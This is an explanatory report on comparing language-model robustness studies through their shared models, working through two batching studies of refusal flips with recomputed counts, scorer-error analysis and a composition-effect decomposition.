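# Comparing two studies of language-model robustness through the models they share

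## What it means to replicate a robustness finding

A language model is a program that answers a piece of text, called the prompt, by continuing it. Its robustness is how well its behaviour holds steady when something that should not matter changes, such as the layout of the prompt, a synonym in the question, or the hardware the model runs on. Researchers measure robustness by running the same model under two conditions and comparing the answers. A robustness finding is a claim about whether and how the behaviour changes, for instance that a model refuses dangerous requests equally often however the user lays them out. Many teams publish such findings, but they seldom test the same list of models, so when two teams disagree, it is hard to tell at first whether one made a mistake or they studied different models.

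Suppose two teams test whether a prompt's layout affects whether a model refuses to do what the prompt asks. Each team gives 1,000 harmful requests to each of five models twice, once with line breaks and once without. The team counts a flip when a model refuses a request in one layout and complies in the other. The flip rate is the share of requests that flip. Models D and E appear in both studies. The counts are fictitious.

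| Model | Flips in the first study | Flips in the second study |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | not tested |
| B | 48 | not tested |
| C | 70 | not tested |
| D | 12 | 11 |
| E | 8 | 9 |
| F | not tested | 2 |
| G | not tested | 0 |
| H | not tested | 3 |
| All five models | 200 of 5,000 (4.0%) | 25 of 5,000 (0.5%) |
| D and E only | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |

The first study reports that layout changes what models refuse, while the second reports that refusals are robust to layout. But D and E, the two models that both studies tested, flipped equally often in each. The eightfold difference between the overall flip rates comes entirely from the other six models, and each study's conclusion is true of the models it tested.

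The matched subset is each study's results for the shared models, the ones both teams tested, which here are D and E. (Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026), a study of refusals, uses the same term for the three models it shares with an earlier study.) Comparing results on the matched subset tests whether the same models behaved the same way twice. A full-set comparison uses each study's overall result, across all its models, and tests whether the two collections of models the teams happened to assemble behaved alike on the whole. Agreement on either comparison does not imply agreement on the other. If D and E had flipped on 150 prompts between them in the second study, and F, G and H on 50, the second team would also have reported 200 flips in 5,000. The overall results would then have matched, even though the flip rate for the shared models had risen from 1.0% to 7.5%.

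If the two studies are compared only on the models they share, the choice of models can't explain a difference in their results, but anything else the teams did differently still could. To see what else might differ, one needs to know how such experiments work.

### Running and scoring a model

A team usually draws its prompts from a benchmark, a published collection of test items. Studies of refusal often use both safety prompts, which are mostly harmful requests that the model should refuse, and capability prompts, which are ordinary questions with known answers. The capability prompts serve as a control. If a change of conditions changes the answers to them as often as it changes the refusals, its effect is not specific to safety.

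A scorer turns the model's text into a label such as "refused" or "correct". The scorer may be a person, a fixed rule, a trained classifier or another language model. Banterhearts Research Lab used a rule that searches for phrases like "I cannot" and "I won't". This rule always gives the same text the same label, but it counts a refusal as compliance if the wording isn't on its list. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, told their models to write the final answer after a fixed marker, then combined text matching, a second language model and checks by hand. Since a flip is a change of label, one can appear when the model only rephrased its refusal and the scorer missed it.

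A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same prompt can yield a different answer on each run. For this reason, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, treat a single run as one draw from a distribution of possible results. The software can instead always pick the most probable token, which removes the random draw. This is called greedy decoding, and researchers select it by setting a parameter called temperature to zero.

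Computers produce random draws from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. An experiment can contain several random processes, so "we fixed the seed" is incomplete unless the report says which process the seed controlled. One seed may decide which prompts the team takes from a benchmark, another the sampling of answers, and a third the starting weights and the order of examples when a developer trains the model. Vaugrante and colleagues ran everything at temperature zero but still used a seed to pick which of several emotional phrases to attach to each task. Banterhearts Research Lab changed its seed from 42 to 137 between two studies. Both used greedy decoding, which does not sample answers randomly, so any effect of the new seed came from another random process.

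Greedy decoding does not guarantee identical answers either. To save time, a server often batches requests, answering several in one computation. The other requests in a batch should not affect an answer, but computers round their numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Kadadekar (2026) notes in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* that changing the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers in runs at temperature zero. The discrepancy is nearly always too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their ranking, so the model picks a different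 token and continues its answer from there.

*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) calls a computation batch invariant if its output for a given request is identical to the last bit regardless of the number of other requests processed with it, their content, and the request's position among them. The definition applies only when the hardware and software are fixed. A different graphics card may round differently even for a request processed alone, so a careful study reports its hardware, numerical precision, inference software and batching.

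### Replication, reproducibility and generalization

"The same result" can mean several things. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) gives widely applicable definitions of three terms. A finding is computationally reproducible if the same data, code and conditions of analysis give consistent results. It is replicated if newly collected data give consistent results for the same question. It generalizes if it holds in contexts or populations other than the original one, which for language models means models, prompts or conditions that the first study did not cover.

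A colleague could follow up the first team's claim about layout in three ways. If she downloads the stored answers, runs the published scorer over them and again counts 200 flips, she has reproduced the result. This is useful, but it only checks the calculation. A scorer that mislabelled polite refusals the first time will mislabel them again, and the National Academies note more generally that exact reproduction repeats any hidden error in the code. If she sends the requests to D and E again and finds a flip rate near 1%, she has replicated the finding for those models. If she tries F, G and H, she is testing whether it generalizes.

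The boundaries between reproduction, replication and generalization are less clear than this suggests. A new greedy run on the identical serving stack should return the same text, so the data, though formally new, add almost nothing to a reproduction. When a later study tests different models, it seems safer to call the result generalization and keep "replication" for the models that the first study tested, even if the first study worded its claim as one about language models in general. One could object that new models are like new participants in a psychology experiment, which still counts as a replication when it is repeated with different students. That comparison holds when the original claim is about a population and the participants are a fair sample of it. Robustness studies rarely meet that condition, because researchers choose models that fit on their hardware or that readers will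 recognise, rather than sampling them at random from all models.

Re-Reading, a technique in which the prompt states the task twice, shows why repeating a finding on the same model should be distinguished from extending it to new ones. Its inventors reported accuracy gains on GPT-3.5 and other models. Vaugrante and colleagues tried it on six models with their own tasks and found a significant gain on the two Llama 3 models, which the inventors had not tested, but none on GPT-3.5. They call this a partial replication, but it is more exact to say that the finding extended to two new models and did not recur on the shared one. Because the tasks also differed, the failure on GPT-3.5 does not show that the original result was wrong.

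The National Academies hold that a single replication can neither guarantee that the original result was correct nor conclusively refute it. They require the two results to be consistent given the uncertainty in the system, but not identical. The more consistent the results are, the more fully one replicates the other. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera arrive at a similar standard for language models, where a repeat succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results.

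Papers in this literature use "reproduce" and "replicate" in opposite senses. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted dozens of publications and found that some make no distinction between the words, a large group uses them as the National Academies do, and a third group swaps them. She traces the swap to a 2009 workshop paper on machine learning, whose author offered little justification beyond finding it reasonable. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes much of computer science, adopted the swapped senses for its badges in 2016 and exchanged its two definitions four years later (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Timoneda and Vallejo Vera still use "replicability" to mean the same data, code and model, while "reproducibility" requires new data. They also reserve "robustness" for findings that survive a change of model or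 prompt, which is closer to what this report calls generalization. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, quote the ACM's current definitions but observe that repeats on commercial models fit neither, since the models change and the published code is often incomplete. They then use the words interchangeably.

### Five kinds of finding

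"Did it replicate?" also has no single answer because a study usually makes several claims, and some may replicate while others don't. Robustness findings come in five kinds, and Kadadekar's work on batching contains all five.

The simplest kind of robustness finding is a rate. In a first study of three models, 0.51% of safety labels changed, or flipped, with the batching. A ratio or difference compares two rates. Kadadekar divides the flip rate on safety prompts by the flip rate on capability prompts and gets 0.94 over fifteen models, so the two rates are close. A finding can also give the direction of change. Over the same fifteen models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. A ranking orders the models, here from one that never flipped on a safety prompt to one that flipped on 2.39% of them. An association relates robustness to some other property across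 models. Models whose wording changed more often under batching also had more safety flips, with a correlation of 0.909, where 1 would mean that the models lie exactly on a rising line.

These further results for D and E are also fictitious. Each team also put 1,000 exam questions to each model in both layouts. In the first study, 5 of the 2,000 answers from D and E changed between right and wrong, and in the second, 20 of 2,000 did. In the first study, 14 of the 20 safety flips went from refusal to compliance, and in the second, 6 flips did.

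Both studies find the same flip rate, 1.0%. The safety-to-capability ratio is 4 (20/5) in one study and 1 (20/20) in the other, a difference due entirely to fifteen exam answers. The direction also reverses, as a change of layout appears to make these models more permissive in the first study and stricter in the second. The ranking holds, with D flipping more often than E in both, but two models would fall in the same order half the time by chance. The two shared models cannot usefully test an association, such as one between flip rate and model size. A straight line passes through any two points, so if the models differ in both size and flip rate, the correlation is always exactly 1 or −1. More prompts would not help, because each model counts as one observation.

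Whether a finding replicates can depend on how the claim is worded. If safety and capability flip rates are 4% and 1% in one study and 0.4% and 0.1% in another, the ratio is four to one in both studies, but the difference shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.3. A team that reports the ratio would conclude that the finding replicated, while a team that reports the difference would find a large drop.

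*Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) applies a scheme called QRA++, which measures agreement differently for four kinds of result. It uses a coefficient of variation for single scores, which is roughly the spread of the repeated scores relative to their average; a correlation for sets of related scores; a statistic of agreement between raters for labels attached to stretches of text; and, for qualitative findings, the proportion that the repeat experiment confirms. To keep that proportion comparable, the paper counts only findings about which of two systems ranks higher. On D and E, that rule would give a perfect score, one ranking confirmed out of one, and would not count the reversal in the direction of the flips.

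## A case with three shared models: refusals under batching

Kadadekar ran two studies of whether batching changes which requests a model refuses, and the second includes all three models from the first. Across all models in the first study, safety labels flipped almost four times as often as capability labels, which suggested that batching affects safety in particular. In the second, they flipped only about a third more often. Readers can use the published counts to check whether the three shared models behaved differently the second time or the added models account for the change.

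### How the two studies worked

The three-model study tested Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all chat models small enough to run on a laptop. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) describes the study's design, an audit of its flips and a smaller rerun. Four days later, Banterhearts Research Lab reported the seven-model study, which added Qwen 2.5 3B, Phi 3.5 Mini, SmolLM2 1.7B and StableLM 2 Zephyr. The largest of the seven has 3.8 billion parameters.

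The main experiment in both studies varied the batch size. The researchers sent each prompt to a model alone, then in groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 simultaneous requests, so that the server processed each group as a batch. They compared each of the five batched answers with the answer to the prompt sent alone, so a single prompt can produce up to five flips. Both studies used greedy decoding, 16-bit precision and the same serving program, vLLM.

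In the seven-model study, each model received 468 safety prompts and 485 capability prompts. The safety prompts were 100 openly harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a refusal), 198 questions from BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, and 50 from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. The capability prompts were multiple-choice questions, 285 from MMLU and 200 from ARC-Challenge. With five comparisons per prompt, each model had 2,340 chances to flip on a safety prompt and 2,425 on a capability prompt.

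The three-model study drew on the same six benchmarks. Kadadekar reports its flip rates, 0.51% for safety and 0.14% for capability, without counts, but these can be inferred from other figures. The audit ended with 36 safety flips from the sweep. A later rerun covered all the study's remaining flips, including 46 from the sweep, so 10 of those 46 were on capability prompts. If the study used as many prompts per model as its successor, the rates are 36 of 7,020 (0.51%) and 10 of 7,275 (0.14%), which match the published rates. This reconstruction and every figure marked "recomputed" below follow from the documents' counts but appear in none of them.

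The studies differed in more than their models:

| | Three-model study | Seven-model study |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | RTX 4080 Laptop, 12 GB | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, 98 GB |
| Seed | 42 | 137 |
| Scorer for refusals | Phrase matching, later corrected | Phrase matching |
| Scorer for TruthfulQA and BBQ | Graded scores | Two labels |
| Manual review of flips | 63 candidates | None |

The lab's report on the seven-model study lists the earlier study's hardware as an A100, a data-centre GPU. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the earlier study's own report lists the laptop GPU, along with the machine's processor and memory. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), which covers both studies, also lists the laptop GPU.

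### The comparison over all models

Across all models in the three-model study, safety comparisons flipped 3.7 times as often as capability comparisons. In the seven-model study, 104 of 16,380 safety comparisons (0.63%) and 79 of 16,975 capability comparisons (0.47%) flipped, a ratio of 1.36. The ratio is lower in the seven-model study because its capability flip rate is more than three times as high, while the safety rates are close.

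Banterhearts Research Lab offered four possible explanations: the added models, the GPU, the seed and the prompts, which it describes as overlapping but not identical. It favoured the added models, noting that StableLM 2 Zephyr and SmolLM2 flip about equally often on safety and capability prompts. It also suggested that a safety flip rate of about 0.6% may be a fundamental property of small and medium-sized models under batching at 16-bit precision, and advised later studies to report that rate instead of the ratio.

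The lab's further results are evidence against a fixed flip rate. When it tested eight more models on the same GPU, 0.85% of safety labels flipped. On three larger models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, 0.34% flipped. Rates for individual models range from 0% to 2.39%, so an average near 0.6% depends on which models are included, as does the ratio.

The eight extra models also reversed the asymmetry, with capability labels flipping more often (1.09%) than safety labels (0.85%). Pooling them with the original seven gives 0.75% for safety and 0.80% for capability, a ratio of 0.94 over fifteen models. Kadadekar concluded from this that batching has no detectable universal tendency to affect safety more than capability. He now treats the first study as a "discovery signal" that the larger one narrowed. His conclusion is about models in general, so it leaves open whether the first study's finding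 held for the three models it came from.

### The same three models

Banterhearts Research Lab compared the studies' safety flips on the shared models. It found 44 flips in 7,020 comparisons, or 0.63%, the same as the rate over all seven models, and concluded that the four added models had not shifted the safety rate. It did not repeat the calculation for capability flips, the part of the ratio that had changed. The ratios below are recomputed from the counts for each model in an appendix to the lab's report.

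| Model | Safety flips | Capability flips | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11 of 2,340 | 3 of 2,425 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 of 2,340 | 9 of 2,425 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 23 of 2,340 | 2 of 2,425 | 11.9 |
| **Three shared models** | 44 of 7,020 (0.63%) | 14 of 7,275 (0.19%) | 3.3 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 26 of 2,340 | 45 of 2,425 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16 of 2,340 | 3 of 2,425 | 5.5 |
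| SmolLM2 1.7B | 9 of 2,340 | 12 of 2,425 | 0.8 |
| StableLM 2 Zephyr | 9 of 2,340 | 5 of 2,425 | 1.9 |
| **Four added models** | 60 of 9,360 (0.64%) | 65 of 9,700 (0.67%) | 0.96 |

On the shared models, the ratio was 3.7 in the first study and 3.3 in the second, so the asymmetry recurred on a different GPU. The four added models, taken as a group, flipped about equally often on both kinds of prompt. Most of the apparent disagreement is therefore due to the choice of models (a composition effect), as the lab suspected. The next section shows how to split such a difference exactly.

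The lab named the wrong models, though. Leaving out StableLM 2 Zephyr and SmolLM2 raises the ratio only from 1.36 to 1.44 (86 of 11,700 against 62 of 12,125, recomputed). Leaving out Phi 3.5 Mini, which produced 45 of the 79 capability flips, raises it to 2.4 (78 of 14,040 against 34 of 14,550, recomputed). The lab reports a ratio of about 1.8 without Phi, which doesn't match its own counts. "Four models at parity" is also a loose description, since Phi has a ratio of 0.6 and Qwen 2.5 3B has a ratio of 5.5.

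The agreement on the shared models also depends largely on one model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which accounts for over half of their safety flips and only two of their capability flips. For the two Llama models alone, the safety flip rate is 1.8 times the capability flip rate (21 of 4,680 against 12 of 4,850, recomputed). Qwen also stood out in the first study's smaller rerun, where it had 11 safety flips and no capability flips, while the two Llama models together had 16 and 5. It may be more accurate to say that Qwen's asymmetry recurred than that all three models share an asymmetry.

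Both studies included a second, smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. A server might not batch simultaneous requests as intended, so the researchers also sent lists of four or eight prompts in a single call, which forces the server to process them together. In the seven-model study, the shared models flipped on 19 of 1,500 safety comparisons and 2 of 1,200 capability comparisons, while the added models flipped on 14 of 2,000 and 10 of 1,600 (recomputed). These results confirm that the pattern doesn't depend on how the requests arrived, but the prompts were a subset of those in the sweep, not a fresh sample.

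The studies agree most firmly on how often a batched answer was identical, character for character, to the answer the model gave alone, which can be measured without a scorer. In the first study, the share of identical answers was between 90.5% and 94.3%, depending on the model and batch size. In the second, it was between 89.8% and 94.3% for the same three models. Phi 3.5 Mini, which is not one of the three, averaged 75%. These shares are based on thousands of answers, whereas the ratios are based on a few dozen flips.

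### The direction of the flips

When the shared models did flip, they flipped in opposite directions in the two studies. The first study's audit counted 26 safety flips towards unsafe behaviour, such as from refusal to compliance, and 18 towards safe behaviour. In the seven-model study, the same models had 7 unsafe flips and 36 safe ones. (One of their 44 flips had no clear direction.)

| Model | First study's audit: unsafe, safe | Seven-model study: unsafe, safe |
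|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10, 0 | 0, 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8, 9 | 3, 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13, 9 | 4, 18 |

The rows for the audit add up to 31 and 18 because *Technical Report 138 v2* gives counts by model only from before a correction that removed five false unsafe flips. The audit covers both the sweep and the experiment with prompt lists. After the correction, the sweep alone had 22 unsafe flips and 14 safe ones. None of this affects the result for Llama 3.2 1B, which flipped only towards unsafe in one study and only towards safe in the other.

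The first study's lean towards unsafe was slight, and its report acknowledges that 26 against 18 is compatible with an even split. Its rerun was more lopsided, with 16 flips from refusal to compliance and 6 the other way, but it adds little to the original count. The researchers had picked the prompts for the rerun partly because they flipped the first time, then ran them through the same models on the same laptop with greedy decoding, so the same prompts should tend to flip the same way again.

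Banterhearts Research Lab observed that the choice of models can't explain the reversal, since it appears within the same three models, and attributed it to the GPU, the seed or both. The observation is correct, but the attribution doesn't follow, because the scoring also differed, and so did the prompts, as the lab notes when it discusses the ratio. The comparison can't separate the effects of these factors, and there may have been smaller differences too. The first report's sample command loads Llama 3.2 1B from a copy republished by another company, Unsloth, while the second lists Meta's original. The first also asked for the "latest" version of vLLM without recording its number.

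The seed is the weaker of the lab's two candidate explanations. The lab writes that different seeds give different draws of the "floating-point perturbation landscape", which implies that the seed affects rounding. But elsewhere in the report it correctly explains that the main source of the flips is the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which the seed does not control. With greedy decoding, the seed could matter only by determining which prompts were used or the order in which they entered the batches, so any difference between seeds 42 and 137 would come from the prompts or the batching.

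The GPU is a more plausible cause, although it need not favour either safe or unsafe flips. Suppose a model assigns almost equal probability to refusing and complying with a prompt. On one GPU, it refuses when the prompt is run alone and complies in all five batches, which counts as five unsafe flips. On another GPU, different rounding makes it comply when the prompt is run alone and refuse in all five batches, which counts as five safe flips. A handful of such prompts could change which kind of flip is more common overall.

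The counts are consistent with this explanation. Qwen 2.5 1.5B flipped on 4, 5, 5, 5 and 4 safety prompts at the five batch sizes, so its 23 flips may come from as few as five prompts. All 44 flips on the shared models could come from as few as twelve model-prompt pairs (recomputed by adding each model's largest number of flips at any one batch size). The reports don't give the number of distinct prompts that flipped, and until someone counts them, 7 against 36 is weaker evidence of a real tendency than it looks.

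The directional flips also include more than changes in refusal. The seven-model report defines them as changes between refusal and compliance, and states that it left out seven flips on TruthfulQA and BBQ, where that division doesn't apply cleanly. But those two benchmarks produced 59 of the 104 safety flips, so at least 52 of the 97 directional flips were changes in truthfulness or stereotyping (recomputed). The first study has the same problem on a smaller scale. Once the five false flips are removed, only 12 of its 44 came from requests that the model should refuse, 8 towards compliance and 4 towards refusal (recomputed). Twelve flips are too few to establish that batching weakened these models' refusals.

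To determine the cause, the lab proposes running all seven models on both GPUs with the same seed. This would work only if the prompts and scorer also stayed the same.

### What manual review left

Most of the first study's flips may have been scoring errors. After the audit, a single reviewer read 63 candidate flips from the three-model study and judged only 17 to be genuine changes in behaviour. The rest were scorer errors, such as counting a rephrased refusal as a flip. Kadadekar therefore lowered his estimate of the safety flip rate to about 0.16%.

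A single curly apostrophe was enough to cause the five false flips, all apparently unsafe, that the audit had already removed. The scorer's phrases had straight apostrophes, so it missed a refusal when a model responded to one AdvBench prompt with "I can't" written with a curly one. The error produced several flips because the comparison runs over several batch sizes.

This kind of error can create the asymmetry that the studies measure. Phrase matching can misread a refusal in more ways than a scorer can misread the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so false flips should be more common on the safety side. The corrected safety rate of 0.16% is close to the first study's capability rate of 0.14%. It may still be slightly too high, since it appears to be 27% of the rate before the apostrophe correction (41 of 7,020, or 0.58%). Taking 27% of the corrected 0.51% gives 0.14% (recomputed), which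 equals the capability rate and leaves no asymmetry.

Nobody has reviewed the flips in the seven-model study by hand, and Banterhearts Research Lab acknowledges that it has not measured the share of false flips outside the first study. If only 27% were genuine, as in the first study, the 44 safety flips on the shared models would shrink to about 12, a rate of 0.17%, compared with 0.19% for capability flips (recomputed). The two ratios, 3.7 and 3.3, could then be close because two similar scorers made similar mistakes on the same models' refusals.

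Applying the 27% mechanically would be risky. It comes from one reviewer, whose judgements nobody else checked, and Kadadekar doesn't say which benchmarks the 63 candidates came from or whether any were capability prompts. The benchmark matters because a rephrased refusal is a likely error on AdvBench but not on BBQ. However, the only other check on the scorer also gives reason to doubt it. In the first study's rerun, a second language model graded some of the answers, and in the sweep it agreed with the phrase matching on about two-thirds of them, barely better than chance given how common each label was.

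### Whether TruthfulQA measures safety

The ratio also depends on whether TruthfulQA is counted as a safety or a capability benchmark, because it has the highest flip rate of the six. In the seven-model study, it supplied about a tenth of the safety prompts but 47 of the 104 safety flips. Both technical reports count it as a safety benchmark. The appendix to Kadadekar's paper lists it as a capability control, but the paper's rates come from the reports and so include it under safety.

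Both reports give flip rates for each benchmark, so readers can recompute the ratio with TruthfulQA moved to the other category or removed. Each cell shows safety flips, then capability flips, then the ratio of the two rates.

| Sweep | TruthfulQA as safety | TruthfulQA as capability | Without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-model study, all models | 104 of 16,380; 79 of 16,975; **1.36** | 57 of 14,630; 126 of 18,725; **0.58** | 57 of 14,630; 79 of 16,975; **0.84** |
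| Rerun of the three-model study | 27 of 1,605; 5 of 1,200; **4.0** | 15 of 1,215; 17 of 1,590; **1.2** | 15 of 1,215; 5 of 1,200; **3.0** |

In the seven-model study, the mild lean towards safety flips reverses whether TruthfulQA is counted as capability or left out. In the rerun of the three-model study, the ratio of safety to capability flip rates drops almost to parity if TruthfulQA counts as capability, but stays at 3.0 if it is left out. TruthfulQA produced 16 of the flips in the audit, and between 8 and 16 of these came from the original three-model sweep. Counting them as capability flips lowers the sweep's ratio from 3.7 to between 1.0 and 2.0. The lower figure compares 20 safety flips in 6,270 with 26 capability flips in 8,025, and the upper compares 28 in 6,270 with 18 in 8,025, both recomputed assuming 50 TruthfulQA prompts per model.

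The seven-model study's published tables don't show how many of the shared models' safety flips came from TruthfulQA, because they give flips by model and by benchmark but never both together. If at least 19 of the 44 did, counting TruthfulQA as a capability benchmark would lower the ratio of safety to capability flip rates from 3.3 to below 1. TruthfulQA accounted for 45% of safety flips across all seven models, and the same share here would be 20 flips. The recomputed ratio would then be 0.9 with TruthfulQA counted as capability (24 of 6,270 against 34 of 8,025) and 2.0 with it excluded (24 of 6,270 against 14 of 7,275).

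TruthfulQA can reasonably be labeled a safety benchmark, because a model that repeats a dangerous misconception may harm someone who believes it, or a capability benchmark, because answering correctly takes knowledge, as it does on MMLU. The choice doesn't affect a claim about refusals, since neither TruthfulQA nor BBQ tests them. On AdvBench and the jailbreaks alone, the seven-model study has 45 flips in 7,700 comparisons (0.58%), 1.3 times its capability rate, and the rerun of the first study has 5 in 825 (0.61%), 1.5 times its capability rate (recomputed). Most of the fourfold asymmetry in the rerun therefore came from questions about misconceptions and stereotypes.

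Banterhearts Research Lab reports that it has kept every scored answer from the seven-model study. Anyone with access to those files could count the shared models' flips by benchmark and by distinct prompt without rerunning any models.

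## What a comparison on shared models can identify

The capability flip rate rose from 0.14% in the first batching study to 0.47% in the seven-model study. The seven-model study added four models that flipped more often, but the three shared models also flipped slightly more than before. We can calculate how much each of these contributed to the rise, but the calculation doesn't explain why the shared models changed, and it is a poor basis for predicting how models outside both studies would behave.

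### What a result depends on

Whether a label flips depends on at least five things, so one can write each outcome as

Y(model, prompt, serving stack, seed, scorer)

where Y is 1 if the label changes between the two conditions under test and 0 if it stays the same. In the batching case, the conditions are two batch sizes, and "serving stack" means everything else about how the model runs, such as the GPU and the software. A study's flip rate is the average of Y over the models and prompts its researchers chose. They usually try only one serving stack, one seed and one scorer, so the flip rate doesn't average over those at all.

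Findings are often worded as if they were averaged over more settings than they were. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives a rule for deciding what to average over, based on a distinction from generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of measurement. If a reported result doesn't specify a factor's setting, and the possible settings are interchangeable, researchers should average over several of them. If the result does specify the setting, as "accuracy with two worked examples" does, each setting needs its own result. When in doubt, Li and Ni keep settings separate, because separating settings that agree only reduces statistical power, while merging settings that disagree can hide a reversal. In their tests on a science benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B beat Qwen2 1.5B when the prompt contained no worked examples and lost when it contained two, but the average showed only that Qwen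 was ahead.

Under this rule, the claim that Qwen 2.5 1.5B flips more often on safety prompts should hold on average across GPUs, because the claim specifies a model but not a GPU. But each batching study used only one GPU.

Researchers also need to know that the condition under test caused the flips. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) controls for this by running each text through the model alone, then alone again, then in a batch. For a small Qwen model, the preferred next token never differed between the two solo runs, but it differed between the solo run and a batch of 32 at 62 of 32,640 positions. Run-to-run variation therefore can't account for the 62 flips.

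The main sweep in the seven-model study ran each prompt alone only once. *Technical Report 138 v2* lists settings for the three-model study that allowed Nvidia's linear-algebra library to use non-deterministic routines. Some flips in either study could therefore be run-to-run variation, although the zero in the control above suggests that there are few. The prompt-list experiment in the seven-model study ran 450 of the same prompts alone a second time, so Banterhearts Research Lab could check for this variation in its stored answers.

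### Splitting a difference between two studies

Let R1 and R2 be the overall flip rates of two studies, and S1 and S2 their flip rates on the shared models alone. Adding and subtracting S1 and S2 gives

R2 − R1 = (S2 − S1) + [(R2 − S2) − (R1 − S1)]

S2 − S1 is the within-model difference, because it compares the same models across the two studies. The square brackets contain the composition effect. R2 − S2 is how much including the second study's other models shifts its overall rate from the rate for the shared models, and R1 − S1 is the same quantity for the first study. Each shared model must have the same weight in both studies, or a change in weights will look like a change in behaviour.

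In the fictitious layout studies, the overall flip rate fell from 4.0% to 0.5%, while models D and E stayed at 1.0%, so the within-model difference is zero. The composition effect is (0.5 − 1.0) − (4.0 − 1.0), or −3.5 percentage points, which is the whole drop in the overall rate.

The batching case is simpler because the three-model study tested only shared models, so R1 equals S1. The table splits three of its results, all recomputed from the counts in the previous section.

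| Result | Three-model study | Seven-model study, shared models | Seven-model study, all models | Within-model difference | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flip rate | 10 of 7,275 (0.137%) | 14 of 7,275 (0.192%) | 79 of 16,975 (0.465%) | +0.055 points | +0.273 points |
| Safety flip rate | 36 of 7,020 (0.513%) | 44 of 7,020 (0.627%) | 104 of 16,380 (0.635%) | +0.114 points | +0.008 points |
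| Share of directional safety flips towards unsafe | 22 of 36 (61%) | 7 of 43 (16%) | 28 of 97 (29%) | −45 points | +13 points |

Composition accounts for 83% of the rise in the capability flip rate (0.273 of 0.328 points), and most of that comes from one model, Phi 3.5 Mini. If it had flipped at the shared models' rate, it would have had about 5 capability flips instead of 45, and the composition effect would have been 0.238 points smaller (recomputed). The within-model difference amounts to four extra flips.

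By contrast, almost all of the small rise in the safety flip rate occurs within the shared models. The safety-to-capability ratio divides one rate by the other, so its two parts multiply instead of adding. The change within the shared models multiplies the ratio of 3.73 by 0.87, and adding the other four models multiplies it by a further 0.42, which gives 1.36 (recomputed).

In the last row of the table, the shared models alone swung 45 points towards safe flips, and the added models offset some of that swing. This qualifies Kadadekar's conclusion that the direction of the flips depends on the set of models, though individual models do differ, and Qwen 2.5 3B, one of the added models, leaned towards unsafe flips.

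The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a version of this kind of split in 1955 for comparing rates between populations with different make-ups. Demographers can use it to estimate how much of the gap between two countries' death rates comes from one country having more old people. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each applied the idea to wage gaps in 1973.

The demographer knows the death rate of seventy-year-olds in both countries, but nobody knows how often Phi 3.5 Mini would have flipped on the laptop, because it appears in only one of the batching studies. If it had flipped only 5 times there, the new conditions would account for its 40 extra flips, even though the formula assigns them to composition. The composition effect therefore measures how much the added models mattered under the seven-model study's conditions. Someone would have to run them under the three-model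 study's conditions to find out whether they would have mattered equally there.

### Four possible patterns

Two studies can agree or disagree on the shared models, and likewise on their full sets of models. Using the table requires telling agreement from disagreement, which is difficult with few models and rare flips.

| Shared models | Full sets | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
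| Agree | Agree | The finding recurred on the shared models, and the other models did not shift the average | Whether the other models behave alike or only average out |
| Agree | Disagree | The finding recurred on the shared models, and the gap between the full sets comes from the others | Whether the others would have behaved the same way in the other study |
| Disagree | Agree | Something besides the choice of models changed the result | What changed it, and whether the finding holds for either set of conditions |
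| Disagree | Disagree | Something besides the choice of models changed the result | What changed it, and how much the choice of models added |

The two studies come closest to agreeing on the safety flip rate, both for the shared models and for the full sets, if 0.51% and 0.63% count as close enough. However, the four added models have a similar rate only on average. The studies agree on the safety-to-capability ratio for the shared models but not for the full sets, and they disagree on the direction of the flips in both comparisons.

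Two studies can agree over their full sets of models but disagree on the models they share. This pattern is the easiest to miss, because a team that compares only the overall results will see agreement and stop. It arises when the within-model difference and the composition effect have opposite signs and similar sizes. In the variant of the layout example where D and E flipped on 150 prompts in the second study instead of 20, the within-model difference was +6.5 points and the composition effect was −6.5 points. Reporting that the finding replicated would have been wrong for the two shared models, the only ones on which anyone could check it.

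### Why a remaining difference has no single explanation

When the shared models do disagree, researchers naturally want to know whether the hardware, the seed or the prompts caused it. If the effects simply add up, the difference on the shared models is

S2 − S1 = effect of serving stack + effect of seed + effect of prompts + effect of scorer

Four factors changed at once between the two studies, so their effects on the shared models' flip rates are confounded. The capability flip rate of these models rose by 0.055 points. The new GPU alone could have caused that rise, or it could have raised the rate by 0.2 points while the new prompts lowered it by 0.145. Reanalyzing the flip rates cannot show which explanation is correct.

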